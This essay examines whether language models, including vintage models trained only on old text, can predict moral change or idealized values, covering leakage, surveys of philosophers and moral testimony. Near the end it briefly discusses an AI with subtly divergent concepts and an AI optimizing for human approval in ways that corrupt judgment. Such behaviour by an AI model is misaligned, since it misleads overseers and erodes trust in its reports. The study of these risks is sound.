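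Some models barely respond to such changes. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic identity moved a model's answers by less than 2% of their error. Borah and colleagues found low sensitivity in Mistral and Qwen models but much higher sensitivity in Llama and DeepSeek models, so stereotyping is not equally strong in every model. But a model that gives everyone the same generic answer will also pass a swap test, so researchers should swap the statements too.

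| | The person's own statements | Another group member's statements |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct label** | Original prediction | Should change if the two people reason differently |
| **Changed label** | Should change little | Shows whether label and statements interact |

Borah and colleagues add a check for unjustified stereotypes by selecting claims that different demographic groups believe equally often, so the demographic label gives no information about the right answer. If swapping the label still changes the prediction, the model is relying on a difference that does not exist in the data.

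Deleting the label isn't enough, because a model can infer it. According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), models infer a user's likely demographics from stereotypical content in a conversation. They rarely name the group when asked, but researchers can detect the inference in the models' internal activity. The rancher's mention of her cattle may have much the same effect as stating her occupation.

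A deliberative poll would allow a test that avoids this problem. Researchers could find pairs of participants with the same demographics and the same first answer, only one of whom changed sides. They would give the model what both had said before the discussion and ask it which one changed. Predicting the group's usual view or predicting no change would do no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. With 200 pairs, guessing would score within about 7 percentage points of 50% in 95% of cases. Researchers would also need to compare the model with a rule that picks whichever person was less certain at the start, since hesitant people may be more likely to change. If the model beat that rule by a clear margin, it would have learned something about how particular people respond to reasons.

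## Models trained only on old text as a test of invention and moral change

Deliberative polls show how people's views change over a few days. History shows how views have changed over decades, but a modern model's training data already includes the outcome. Vintage models can avoid this problem because they are trained only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers can ask such a model about what came later and compare its answers with what happened. If the corpus contains no text from after that date, the model can't recall later inventions, events or moral views.

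### Talkie and its twin

The largest well-documented model of this kind is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) released in April 2026 and describe in *Introducing talkie*. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose this cutoff because later works are still under copyright in the United States.

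For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on modern web text. The modern model did better on standard tests overall, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Poor transcription may explain some of the remaining gap. In a separate experiment, training on old books transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same books. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

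Levine and colleagues tested whether a model can learn something new to it by asking vintage models of several sizes to write short programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991. The prompt contained a few example programs, and a problem counted as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. The vintage models did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, though they improved slowly with size. All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a small edit of an example.

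In the most interesting case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model that makes 100 small edits to an example will sometimes make the right one by chance.

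Talkie's weak results give little evidence of what stronger models can do, since it scores about the same as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on one test of everyday common sense. A vintage model as capable as those that now solve open problems in mathematics would be a much better test of invention, but nobody has built one. Levine and colleagues planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In mid-September, their website still listed it as a plan, and no larger vintage model seems to have appeared since. They also suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935, but they report no results yet.

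### Forecasts and surprise

Talkie's forecasts are hard to score. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it described a 2026 in which steamships take ten days to travel between London and New York, and that it considered a second world war unlikely. But Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* describes a user's test in which it predicted that another world war would break out in 1936. Quoting only the 1936 answer would make the model look prescient. For a fair test, researchers would need to ask the question many times, record how often the model gives each answer, and also ask about wars that never happened.

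Levine and colleagues tried a more systematic approach. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured how surprising talkie found each one, in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise}=\frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length of the description in bytes}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the exact text. If the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of $2^{-100}$, the surprise is 1 bit per byte. Talkie's average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off.

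This pattern is expected from a model that wasn't trained on text about later events, but it isn't a good measure of foresight. A report of the first Moon landing contains names such as "Apollo 11", to which a model would give a low probability even if it confidently predicted that people would reach the Moon. A more informative test would compare true descriptions with false ones in similar words, such as a landing in which the crew returned safely and one in which they didn't. If the model usually gave the true version a higher probability, it would have predicted something about the event itself.

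Surprise is also an unreliable check on the cutoff. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a vintage model on 12,262 classical Chinese books with an intended cutoff of 1840. The model's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But it began to rise before 1840, apparently because the court chronicles that supplied much of the corpus's recent history ended in 1820. So surprise partly reflects which sources the corpus contains. It also did not reveal later text that Liu found by searching the corpus, including at least four whole books probably written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

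### Later text in old corpora

Talkie's corpus also contains some text from after its cutoff date. When asked who was US president in 1936, the model names Franklin Roosevelt and lists laws from his New Deal. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This undermines any forecast about that war, since a correct answer could come from the later text. Levine and colleagues had automatically filtered the corpus for anachronisms, but old books often contain newer introductions or footnotes, and library catalogs sometimes give the wrong date.

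Training after pretraining can also introduce modern influences. To turn talkie into a conversation partner, Levine and colleagues first finetuned it on material from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, encyclopedias and similar old books. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its answers and trained it to produce the kind that Claude rated highly. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this process makes its behavior less true to the period, and an earlier version wrote in the style of internet lists afterward. If Claude also gave higher ratings to answers with modern moral attitudes, talkie could have picked up those attitudes even with no modern books in its pretraining data. Researchers who want to study its values should therefore use the base version, which was only pretrained.

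Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to close this second route when they built TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained the 7.24-billion-weight model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For its conversational training, they kept an answer only if every word, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", appeared in the old passage the answer was based on. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them. TypewriterLM then learned to write questions itself and produced about 288,000 more examples.

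This rule keeps out modern words, but modern values could still enter through the language model that helped select the examples. If that model rated passages by suffragists as better answers than passages by their opponents, the selection would shift TypewriterLM's answers toward support for women's suffrage, even though every word was from before 1913.

Luo and colleagues checked vintage models for leaks by asking them to explain historical events from before and after their cutoffs. Under the more lenient of two scoring rules, one conversational version of TypewriterLM explained 20.3% of earlier events correctly and 0.6% of later ones. For Talkie, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%.

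The low leak rates are probably underestimates. TypewriterLM's 0.6% is about seven of 1,168 later events. The model explains earlier events about a fifth of the time, so if it explains leaked events as reliably, its corpus covers about 35 of them. The true number could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than a famous earlier one. It could also be lower, since some of the seven answers might be good guesses from the wording of the question.

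Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to later volumes of journals. These had passed the date filter because library catalogs often date a journal by its first issue. A volume that discusses the Civil Rights Act is likely to also contain later attitudes to race. Luo and colleagues warn that leaked social values are harder to detect than leaked facts. A researcher can test a model for information about a 1964 law, but if its answers support racial equality, the source might be a leaked journal or an abolitionist pamphlet.

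### Does a vintage model have a point of view?

A model that is supposed to predict how people's values will change should first understand what those people think. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built *Chronologic* to measure how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts, mostly by little-known authors. One question is about how an Indian nationalist historian, in a 1922 book, would have described Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. The historian wrote that Indians had led the way, while an 1882 British government report gave Macaulay much of the credit.

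There are two ways to score a model. The first is to measure whether it assigns a higher probability to the real answer than to wrong or anachronistic ones. The second is to have the model write its own answer and have other models judge it. The two sets of scores in the table are not comparable.

| Scoring | Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
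| Probability of answers | Talkie (base) | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| | Talkie's web-trained twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Written answers | Talkie (conversational) | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |

Talkie's probabilities fit the period better than those of any other model that Underwood and colleagues scored this way, but GPT-5.6 does far better when the models have to write. This is a problem for tests of foresight, which need a model that understands its period and doesn't know what came next. GPT-5.6 understands the period quite well but has read about what followed. Talkie has read little about later events, but it often can't express what it has learned about the period.

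Talkie also doesn't write from a consistent date. Its corpus covers many decades, and when a question called for writing from a particular year, an automated judge dated its answers 12.6 years too late on average. According to Futurism, Duvenaud says the model can't identify its own cutoff date. If a researcher asks what people will think "in fifty years" and the model answers as if it were 1870, the forecast is for 1920, which its corpus covers, so an impressive prediction could come entirely from recall. The question should instead name the year, such as 1980.

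### Early attempts to predict later values

In *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to test how well AI systems can predict moral change. They wanted AI systems to anticipate moral progress so that the systems wouldn't lock in the mistakes of the present. They made one small and one large language model for each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for the people of the time. They then summarized each model's answers to more than 5,000 questions about moral dilemmas, values and worldviews as a profile of 19 numbers.

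In the prediction task, called PG-Predict, a separate AI model moves through history one century at a time. In each century, it learns from the preferences of that century's stand-in. It earns a higher score the more its own profile resembles those of later centuries. One group of methods simply adopts the current preferences. Another extends the trend. With $\omega_n$ as the preference for an answer in the current century and $\omega_{n-1}$ as the preference in the previous one, the more elaborate version predicts

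$$\tilde\omega_{n+1}=2\omega_n-\omega_{n-1}$$

for the next century. If a preference rose from −0.2 to 0.2, the method predicts 0.6 a century later and 1.0 a century after that.

Extending the trend raised the best score from 23.3 to 29.5 with one training technique. The highest score overall, 31.7, came from a method that used another technique and only adopted current preferences. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive.

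The century models are also not vintage models, because Qiu and colleagues made them by further training Meta's Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. The 18th-century model may therefore know that slavery was later abolished. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* by Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) suggests that such knowledge is hard to remove by further training. They finetuned GPT-4o-mini on passages from 1905 to 1914, and its style then fooled an automated judge. But when experts had to pick the authentic passage from four answers, they chose correctly 56% of the time and chose the finetuned model's answer 30% of the time. ProgressGym used far more historical text, which may have worked better, but Qiu and colleagues say that their models had limited success in reflecting historical trends in values.

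For a more recent paper, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), researchers had talkie and GPT-5.5 judge twelve practices, including contraception, the death penalty, interracial marriage and paid work for married women. The two models gave opposite judgments on ten. For example, talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful". So talkie seems to have absorbed older moral views.

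The contrast is partly due to how the questions were selected, because four of the twelve came from a list of survey items on which American opinion had changed a great deal. Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's verdicts on eight of the practices with the earliest available Gallup polls. The two agreed on five, which is unimpressive because coin flips would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 or later, so some disagreement could reflect changes in opinion after talkie's cutoff.

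Yakura and colleagues were studying how conversations with talkie affect people's beliefs about the past, so they asked the model for its own judgments rather than predictions. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model trained only on old text can anticipate later moral views.

### Causes that were already in print

Even if a vintage model anticipated later views, it might only be repeating arguments already in its corpus. Thomas Clarkson published an essay against the slave trade in 1786, almost half a century before Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire. Mary Wollstonecraft argued for women's rights in 1792, and British women got the vote on equal terms with men in 1928. A model with a cutoff of 1913 could predict growing concern for animals by repeating arguments from Henry Salt's *Animals' Rights*, published in 1892.

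But the model's corpus would also contain replies to Salt. PROGRESS, a research project on moral progress at Utrecht University, notes that two hundred years ago people ridiculed the idea of treating animals humanely. To forecast correctly, the model has to give the minority view more weight than its share of the text. A correct forecast could still be luck, or the model might favor humane-sounding answers in general.

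A better test would ask the model to predict which of many minority causes would succeed. In 1913, organized movements were campaigning for votes for women, a ban on alcohol, an end to experiments on animals and a single tax on land. Votes for women succeeded, the United States banned alcohol nationwide from 1920 to 1933, and the other two causes never succeeded. A model that rated votes for women as more likely to succeed than the land tax, and judged dozens of other causes as accurately, would be doing more than recalling a minority view.

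The score would have to count false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 100 minority causes eventually prevail. A model that predicts success for all 100 identifies every winner but doesn't distinguish winners from losers. If a model instead predicts success for 20 causes, including 8 of the winners, 40% of those predictions are right, which is four times the base rate.

Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* quotes the philosopher Mike Huemer, who argues that attitudes on war, slavery, democracy, women's suffrage, torture and many other issues have moved in the same liberal direction for centuries. If he is right, a model could do very well by always predicting the more liberal view, a rule it might have learned from any 19th-century book about progress. The test therefore needs issues on which opinion reversed or stalled, because predicting when the liberal trend would fail requires some understanding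 of the particular issue. In the United States, for instance, support for the death penalty fell until the mid-1960s and then rose for about thirty years.

### Moral change and reflection

A vintage model that passes this test has predicted what later people believed, which may differ from what earlier people would have concluded if they had thought longer.

Public opinion can change without anyone reflecting or changing their mind. If 30% of older people and 70% of younger people accept contraception, and the two groups are the same size, overall support is 50%. Once the older group has died and been replaced by a new generation with 70% support, overall support is 70%. Wars, new technology, migration and laws also change moral views, sometimes by changing which arguments people hear and sometimes just by changing what seems normal.

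Yakura and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers would take a model with a 1930 cutoff and continue training two copies toward 1950, one with texts about the Second World War and one without. If the two models ended up with different moral views, that would suggest that those views depended on the war. The evidence would be weak, though, because there is no real history without the war to check the second model against. The war also affected almost everything people wrote in the 1940s, so researchers would have to construct much of the second model's corpus themselves.

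Later moral views can also be worse than earlier ones. A model trained on German text up to 1932 might correctly predict that acceptance of the persecution of Jews would grow over the next six years. Its forecast would be accurate, but it would not be a guide to what Germans would have valued on reflection. ProgressGym's scoring has this problem. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress, yet they call similarity to later centuries a "measure of progress".

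Huemer would probably see more value in historical forecasts. He takes the fact that the changes fit together into one coherent ethical outlook as evidence that people have been discovering moral truths. On that view, history is a slow and noisy form of reflection, and a model that predicts its course has learned something about where good reasoning leads. The history of abolition supports this view to some extent, since abolitionists persuaded many people by argument, some of whom gave up money or status as a result. But a common outlook could also have a common cause that has nothing to do with moral truth, such as growing wealth or literacy. Forecasting accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because forecasts would be scored against the same later opinions under both.

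Individual writers would test reflection better than whole societies. Yakura and colleagues suggest continuing a vintage model's training on one person's work up to a certain date, then testing it on that person's later writings. The paired test suggested for deliberative polls would work here too, for example with two authors who both defended the death penalty at forty, only one of whom opposed it at sixty. Researchers would have to use first editions, since authors often revise their earlier books. Bereavement or a new circle of friends can change a person's mind, as argument can, so it would help to choose authors who explained why they changed and to check whether the model also predicted those reasons.

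## Whether retrieving published reflection is a legitimate route to idealized values

A vintage model that forecast growing concern for animals by repeating Henry Salt's arguments would have shown little foresight, but Salt could still have been right. Contamination bears on whether a recalled answer is evidence that the model can go beyond what people have written, not on whether the answer is right. Similarly, nobody could use an almanac to find the height of an unmeasured mountain, but the height it gives for Mont Blanc is still correct.

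Recall changes the reason for trusting an answer. If a model worked out where reflection on factory farming would lead, the reason to trust its answer would be its record on similar questions. If it recalled the answer from essays, the reason would be the quality of those essays, which people can judge without the model.

People who mistake a model's repetition of published arguments for independent judgment may count the same evidence twice. Suppose a philosopher is 70% confident that one of her arguments is sound. She asks a model, which she thinks is right about such arguments 80% of the time, and it agrees with her. If its judgment is independent of hers, her confidence should rise to about 90%. If it is repeating her own article, its agreement gives her no new evidence, and her confidence should stay at 70%.

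### The case for retrieval

People have already done some of the reflection that idealized values call for, and philosophers have published a lot of it. For example, they have been answering Peter Singer's drowning child argument since 1972. A model trained on that exchange can give someone in a minute what would take her months to find. The replies are as useful as the argument, because many come from people who were trying to refute it.

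People also reflect by consulting other people's arguments. Someone who seeks wide reflective equilibrium could hardly think of every relevant principle and argument herself, and Railton's A+ would know the arguments other people had given and their critics' replies. If a person would have to read these arguments anyway, it is legitimate to get them from a model.

The literature may also contain real discoveries. A guest post for Forethought argues that philosophers have learned some things that aren't obvious, such as that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by people's average well-being, is wrong. Its author also expects models to pick up many human intuitions from text, and notes that current models describe pointless intense pain as bad. These points give some support to retrieval. But the example from philosophy is a theory that most philosophers reject, and it is easier to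 show that a theory fails than to show which one succeeds. A model may therefore be a better guide to which views face serious objections than to which view people would finally accept.

### Who the philosophers are

The best evidence about what philosophers think comes from Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers to take a survey, and 23% completed it. The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned toward each answer.

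| Question | Most common answer | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first trimester? | Yes, 82% | No, 13% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | No, 75% | Yes, 18% |
| Should one switch a runaway trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Should one push a man off a footbridge to save the five? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Is eating meat permissible in ordinary circumstances? | Yes, 48% | No, 45% |
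| Are any flies conscious? | No, 38% | Yes, 35% |
| Which ethical theory is right? | Virtue ethics (character), 37% | Deontology (duties and rights), 32%; consequentialism (outcomes), 31% |

These philosophers do not represent humanity as a whole. About three-quarters of the respondents were men, nearly half were American, and 80% placed themselves in the analytic tradition, the dominant style of philosophy in English-speaking countries. Outside six English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only people who publish in English. They also left out questions from non-Western traditions because they couldn't find suitable ones that enough respondents would recognize.

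An unrepresentative group can still be right. Mathematicians are unusual people, but that is no reason to doubt their theorems. If moral questions have answers that anyone could find by thinking carefully, it matters little who does the thinking. But if idealized values depend on where a person starts, the conclusions of American philosophers may be a poor guide to what a Korean nurse would value after reflection. It would help if a model drew on religious commentaries, court decisions, memoirs and reports of deliberative polls as well as philosophy journals, but this would still leave out the many people who reflect seriously and never publish anything.

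Deliberative polls could also help explain why philosophers differ from the public. Most Americans supported the death penalty for murder in 2020, while three-quarters of the philosophers opposed capital punishment. Perhaps reflection turns people against it, or perhaps people who already oppose it are more likely to become philosophers. If ordinary citizens moved toward the philosophers' view during such polls, that would be some evidence that reflection changes people's views. If they didn't, a model that reported the philosophers' view as humanity's idealized view would probably be wrong about most of humanity.

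### How much they disagree

The answer a model would retrieve about eating meat depends largely on which philosopher it draws from. Specialists are also divided. Among respondents who specialized in normative ethics, the study of what makes actions right or wrong, 49% favored vegetarianism or veganism, only slightly more than the 45% of all respondents. Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their results as a guide to it.

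More time may not help much. Bourget and Chalmers had run a similar survey in 2009, and some philosophers answered both. For most views, support in this group changed by less than 2 percentage points in eleven years, which the researchers take as support for the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds. However, this figure measures only net change. Support would stay the same if 100 people gave up a view and 100 others adopted it.

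Disagreement is a good reason not to retrieve a single verdict, but a model can report the full range of views and the reasons for each. A person deciding whether to eat meat can learn from both sides without knowing in advance which is right. If careful reflection leads different people to different views on meat, reporting the split is more accurate than picking one side.

### Order and wording

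Philosophers' judgments also depend on things that shouldn't matter. Early experiments on this mostly tested people without philosophical training, so defenders of philosophical intuition could reply that experts would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by changing the order in which philosophers read pairs of moral cases. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's.

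In a larger experiment, reported in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Participants rated two trolley cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Everyone rated the switch case. Some also rated a case in which a person pushes a hiker in front of a runaway boxcar, and others rated a version in which a trapdoor drops the victim instead.

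When participants read about the switch first, 24% gave the switch and the push the same rating, compared with 45% when they read about the push first. Philosophers showed about the same effect as everyone else. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated their two cases equally rose from 26% to 56%, although this group was too small to show that specialists are more easily swayed than other philosophers.

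The wording mattered even more in another task. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options described how many people would die, compared with 32% when equivalent options described how many would be saved. Asking people to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce either effect, even though they took almost twice as long to answer.

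These results count more against quick judgments than against published work. Participants told to reflect typically spent about a minute and a half on the first trolley case, while philosophers can spend years on an article and then have to answer critics who approach the problem from the other direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the classic articles on trolley cases, would change her verdict if the cases came in a different order.

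General principles may also be more stable than judgments about cases. In the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who read about the switch first accepted that harming someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect, compared with 46% of those who read the cases in the other order. The later experiment found no clear difference, with figures of 59% and 62%. Asking a model for a fresh judgment wouldn't avoid the instability, since Libert and colleagues found that rewording a scenario could almost completely reverse a model's choices.

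### Common arguments and good arguments

A survey counts each philosopher once, but a corpus contains far more text about some views than others. Suppose forty textbooks summarize an argument and a single article identifies a mistake in it. Pretraining gives a model forty chances to learn the argument and one to learn that it contains a mistake. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, small models learned to reproduce solutions reliably only after training on around a hundred copies of a test, so a model might learn almost nothing from the one article.

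How often an argument appears in published text is some evidence of its quality. Teachers and writers tend to repeat arguments that they find convincing, and they drop some that turn out to be confused. But they also repeat arguments that are easy to teach or outrageous enough to hold a class's attention, and many texts describe a view only to reject it.

Asking a model for the best objection to an argument, instead of for a verdict, may lead it to retrieve the neglected article, but someone still has to judge the objection. Moral questions have nothing like the proof that settled the 3SUM problem, so a model could favor the popular side of one for years without anyone noticing.

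### Whose reflection counts

Idealized values belong to a particular person or group, and philosophers' conclusions come from someone else's reflection. In Railton's example, clear fluids suit Lonnie, a traveler, because he is dehydrated. A traveler with a different illness might need something else, so a library of other travelers' conclusions wouldn't settle what Lonnie should drink. But he might learn from it the fact he was missing, that milk makes dehydration worse.

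How much this objection matters depends on the account of idealized values.

| Account | What published reflection can supply | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's ideal adviser | Facts and arguments the adviser would know | How this person, with her own character, would respond to them |
| Firth's ideal observer | Careful reactions from many people | The reaction of someone who knows every non-ethical fact |
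| Wide reflective equilibrium | Principles, arguments and background theories | The person's own decisions about what to revise |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Signs of where different traditions agree | What people would wish if they had grown up further together |

Retrieval is easiest to defend on Firth's account, because his ideal observers all react in the same way, so it doesn't matter whose reflection comes closest to theirs. It also fits wide reflective equilibrium, which requires people to consider one another's arguments. On Railton's account, idealized values depend on the individual, so a model that knows only the literature can at most help with the preliminary work.

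David Sobel's 1994 criticism of ideal advisers complicates this ranking. He argued that a single adviser may be unable to appreciate all the lives a person could lead. For example, part of what it is like to live as an Amish person who knows little of the outside world is not knowing the alternatives, but an adviser who has sampled every life knows them. Published memoirs partly avoid this problem because no single person has to live all the lives. But Sobel's point concerns experience, and a memoir only describes it.

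Retrieval is harder to defend against Connie Rosati's 1995 criticism. She argued that acquiring so much information could change a person so deeply that it's unclear why her new preferences should have authority over the original person. A model that predicts what someone would want after absorbing the whole philosophical literature is describing a person very unlike her, with habits of thought she may not want. Yudkowsky's preference for short distances suggests remedying this by giving her one argument at a time and letting her decide whether to go on.

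### Taking a moral view on someone's word

A person who accepts a model's correct verdict may still be missing something. Philosophers discuss this under the heading of moral testimony. In one example, Eleanor enjoys meat but begins to wonder whether eating it is wrong. A reliable friend tells her that it is, and she believes the friend without thinking further. Many philosophers find this odd, although they would not find it odd if she trusted the friend about whether animals can suffer.

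Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains the oddity by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. On Hills's account, someone who understands why a moral claim is true can:

- follow another person's explanation of it;
- explain it in her own words;
- draw the conclusion from the reasons;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case with similar reasons;
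- give the reasons when she has only the conclusion;
- do the same in a similar case.

These abilities usually take practice. Hills thinks they matter because they help people judge new cases and because an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told her to does the right thing, but on this view her action lacks moral worth.

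Hills's list also works as a test for models. By drawing on thousands of explanations in its training data, a model could explain in new words why eating meat is wrong, and could reason from the explanation to the conclusion or back. The two abilities that involve similar cases are harder to fake if nobody has written about those cases, because they require at least recombination. A model with only the other four abilities could still be useful, but would help little with new questions.

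Critics think that Hills makes too much of the oddity. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) replies that mere knowledge need not be bad, even if understanding is better. Hills accepts part of this, since she thinks that people with poor moral judgment should sometimes just do as a better judge tells them. Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) goes further, arguing that trusting moral testimony is no more problematic than trusting other testimony. Her examples are ordinary requests for advice. In one, an engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money toward the wedding. Because they have an interest in the answer, they ask a disinterested friend. Reflecting longer on their own might only give them more chances to talk themselves into the convenient conclusion.

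Sliwa explains Eleanor's case differently. Sensible people disagree about eating meat, so a friend who is reliable in general may not be reliable on this question. The same would be true if experts disagreed about whether a painting was a Monet or a fake. This suggests a limit on retrieval. Philosophers are split 48% to 45% on eating meat, so a bare verdict from a model deserves little trust, however many books the model learned from.

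Sarah McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) draws a broader puzzle from such cases. If some moral facts are hard to discover, some people should be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem as natural as deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* answers that moral deference seems suspicious because it amounts to deferring to an equal. McGrath (2023) argues that moral deference can make sense even when the other person has no extra non-moral information. Only tests on new questions could show whether a model's moral judgment is as good as a person's, or better, so contamination matters here too.

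Some of these worries are weaker if the model predicts instead of advising. "You would conclude that eating meat is wrong" is a claim about Eleanor's psychology, and trusting it is more like trusting a doctor's prognosis. But if she stops eating meat because of the prediction, she still lacks the understanding that reflection would have given her. She would do better to ask the model for the arguments and then question them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that people can gain understanding through cooperative testimony, and a long conversation about reasons seems closer to that than a one-line verdict.

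### Human-like philosophy

Retrieval can help people think about old questions, but Carlsmith is mainly concerned with extending human concepts to new questions. Even if there is no single correct way to decide a question such as whether medical experiments on pigs are permissible, people may still care about deciding it in *their* way. He therefore asks for "human-like" philosophy, the kind humans would endorse on reflection, and leaves open whether it is also correct in some absolute sense.

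Carlsmith separates the ability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the ability, so he worries more about disposition. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that overlaps heavily with honesty but isn't the same. If the two concepts agree on every case people have written about, retrieval can't reveal the difference. The AI would give excellent answers about white lies and false advertising, and would depart from human judgments only in unprecedented situations.

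He doesn't think every such difference would be a disaster. People get ethical questions wrong all the time, and an AI that is unsure can often ask them. He also doesn't think anyone has to solve all of philosophy before building advanced AI. For training, he recommends examples of people applying a concept to a new situation as it arises, more than the broad theoretical arguments in most academic papers. If he is right, the philosophical literature is not the best text for teaching models how to extend human concepts.

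Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency and decision theory, is more pessimistic. In a reply to Carlsmith's essay, he warns that AIs may become better than people in most areas while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted, and that by then it may be too late to stop. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and Dai doubts that people's judgments would stay reliable if a much more capable AI were optimizing for their approval.

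Dai also argues that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so much. As a rough measure of that disagreement, 38% of the survey respondents who chose exactly one of the three main ethical theories chose virtue ethics, the most popular. If exactly one of the theories is correct, at least 62% of these philosophers are wrong. This figure overstates the practical problem, since the theories imply the same answer in many everyday cases. And if no theory is objectively correct, the disagreement needn't involve any error.

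A model that retrieves published reflection still has to weigh traditions against one another. Dai considers two options, imposing one tradition on everyone or reproducing the whole range of human philosophies, and finds both unattractive. Current training instead gives more weight by default to traditions with more text online, and nobody has defended this as a fair way to represent humanity.

Retrieval could also limit how good a model's values become. A Forethought podcast episode discusses the worry that rejecting moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in mediocre values. Opposition to slavery once seemed weird to most people, and a model trained then to avoid strange conclusions would have retrieved the standard defenses of slavery. Dai's *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* raises the related problem that an AI accepting human correction would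 often have to accept it from people who are wrong about very important matters, even if the AI were the better philosopher.

The guest post for Forethought describes two plans for getting past this ceiling. In one, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, those AIs grade better ones, and so on. This works only if graders can recognize philosophy that is better than their own. In the other plan, which comes from Carl Shulman, developers would build several AIs that reason differently, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions. They would test which does best on questions people can check, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask it about philosophy.

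Shulman's plan also argues from easy questions to hard ones, and contamination threatens it in the same way, because the winner may just have the best memory. New questions would solve that problem, but the post's author concedes that good reasoning may not be enough in ethics, where the right answer may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

### Where the literature runs out

Some questions have no published answer for a model to retrieve. People have written at length about manipulation by advertisers, salespeople and parents, who can only guess how their words will affect someone. No tradition of thought covers Carlsmith's example of an AI that can predict how someone will respond to each phrasing and may face choices too complicated to explain to anyone or too urgent to wait for an answer. A model could still combine existing ideas about consent and autonomy to address such a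 case.

Old verdicts can also stop applying when the facts behind them change. In the early 1960s, a hospital committee in Seattle decided which patients with kidney failure would get one of its few dialysis machines, and writers argued about whether a patient's job or family should count. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare to nearly all Americans with kidney failure, so a model that repeated a 1965 verdict about who should get dialysis would be answering a question that American hospitals now rarely face. The principles from that debate are still useful for allocating scarce organs and ventilators.

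Future changes may undermine much more central ideas. "One person, one vote" assumes that nobody can make a thousand copies of themselves before an election. Philosophers already discuss mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces a person's brain. In Bourget and Chalmers' survey, 54% thought that the person would die and 28% that she would survive. If uploads existed and asked for the vote, a model could retrieve what philosophers thought in 2020, before anyone had met an upload, but people who had lived and worked with uploads might see the question differently.

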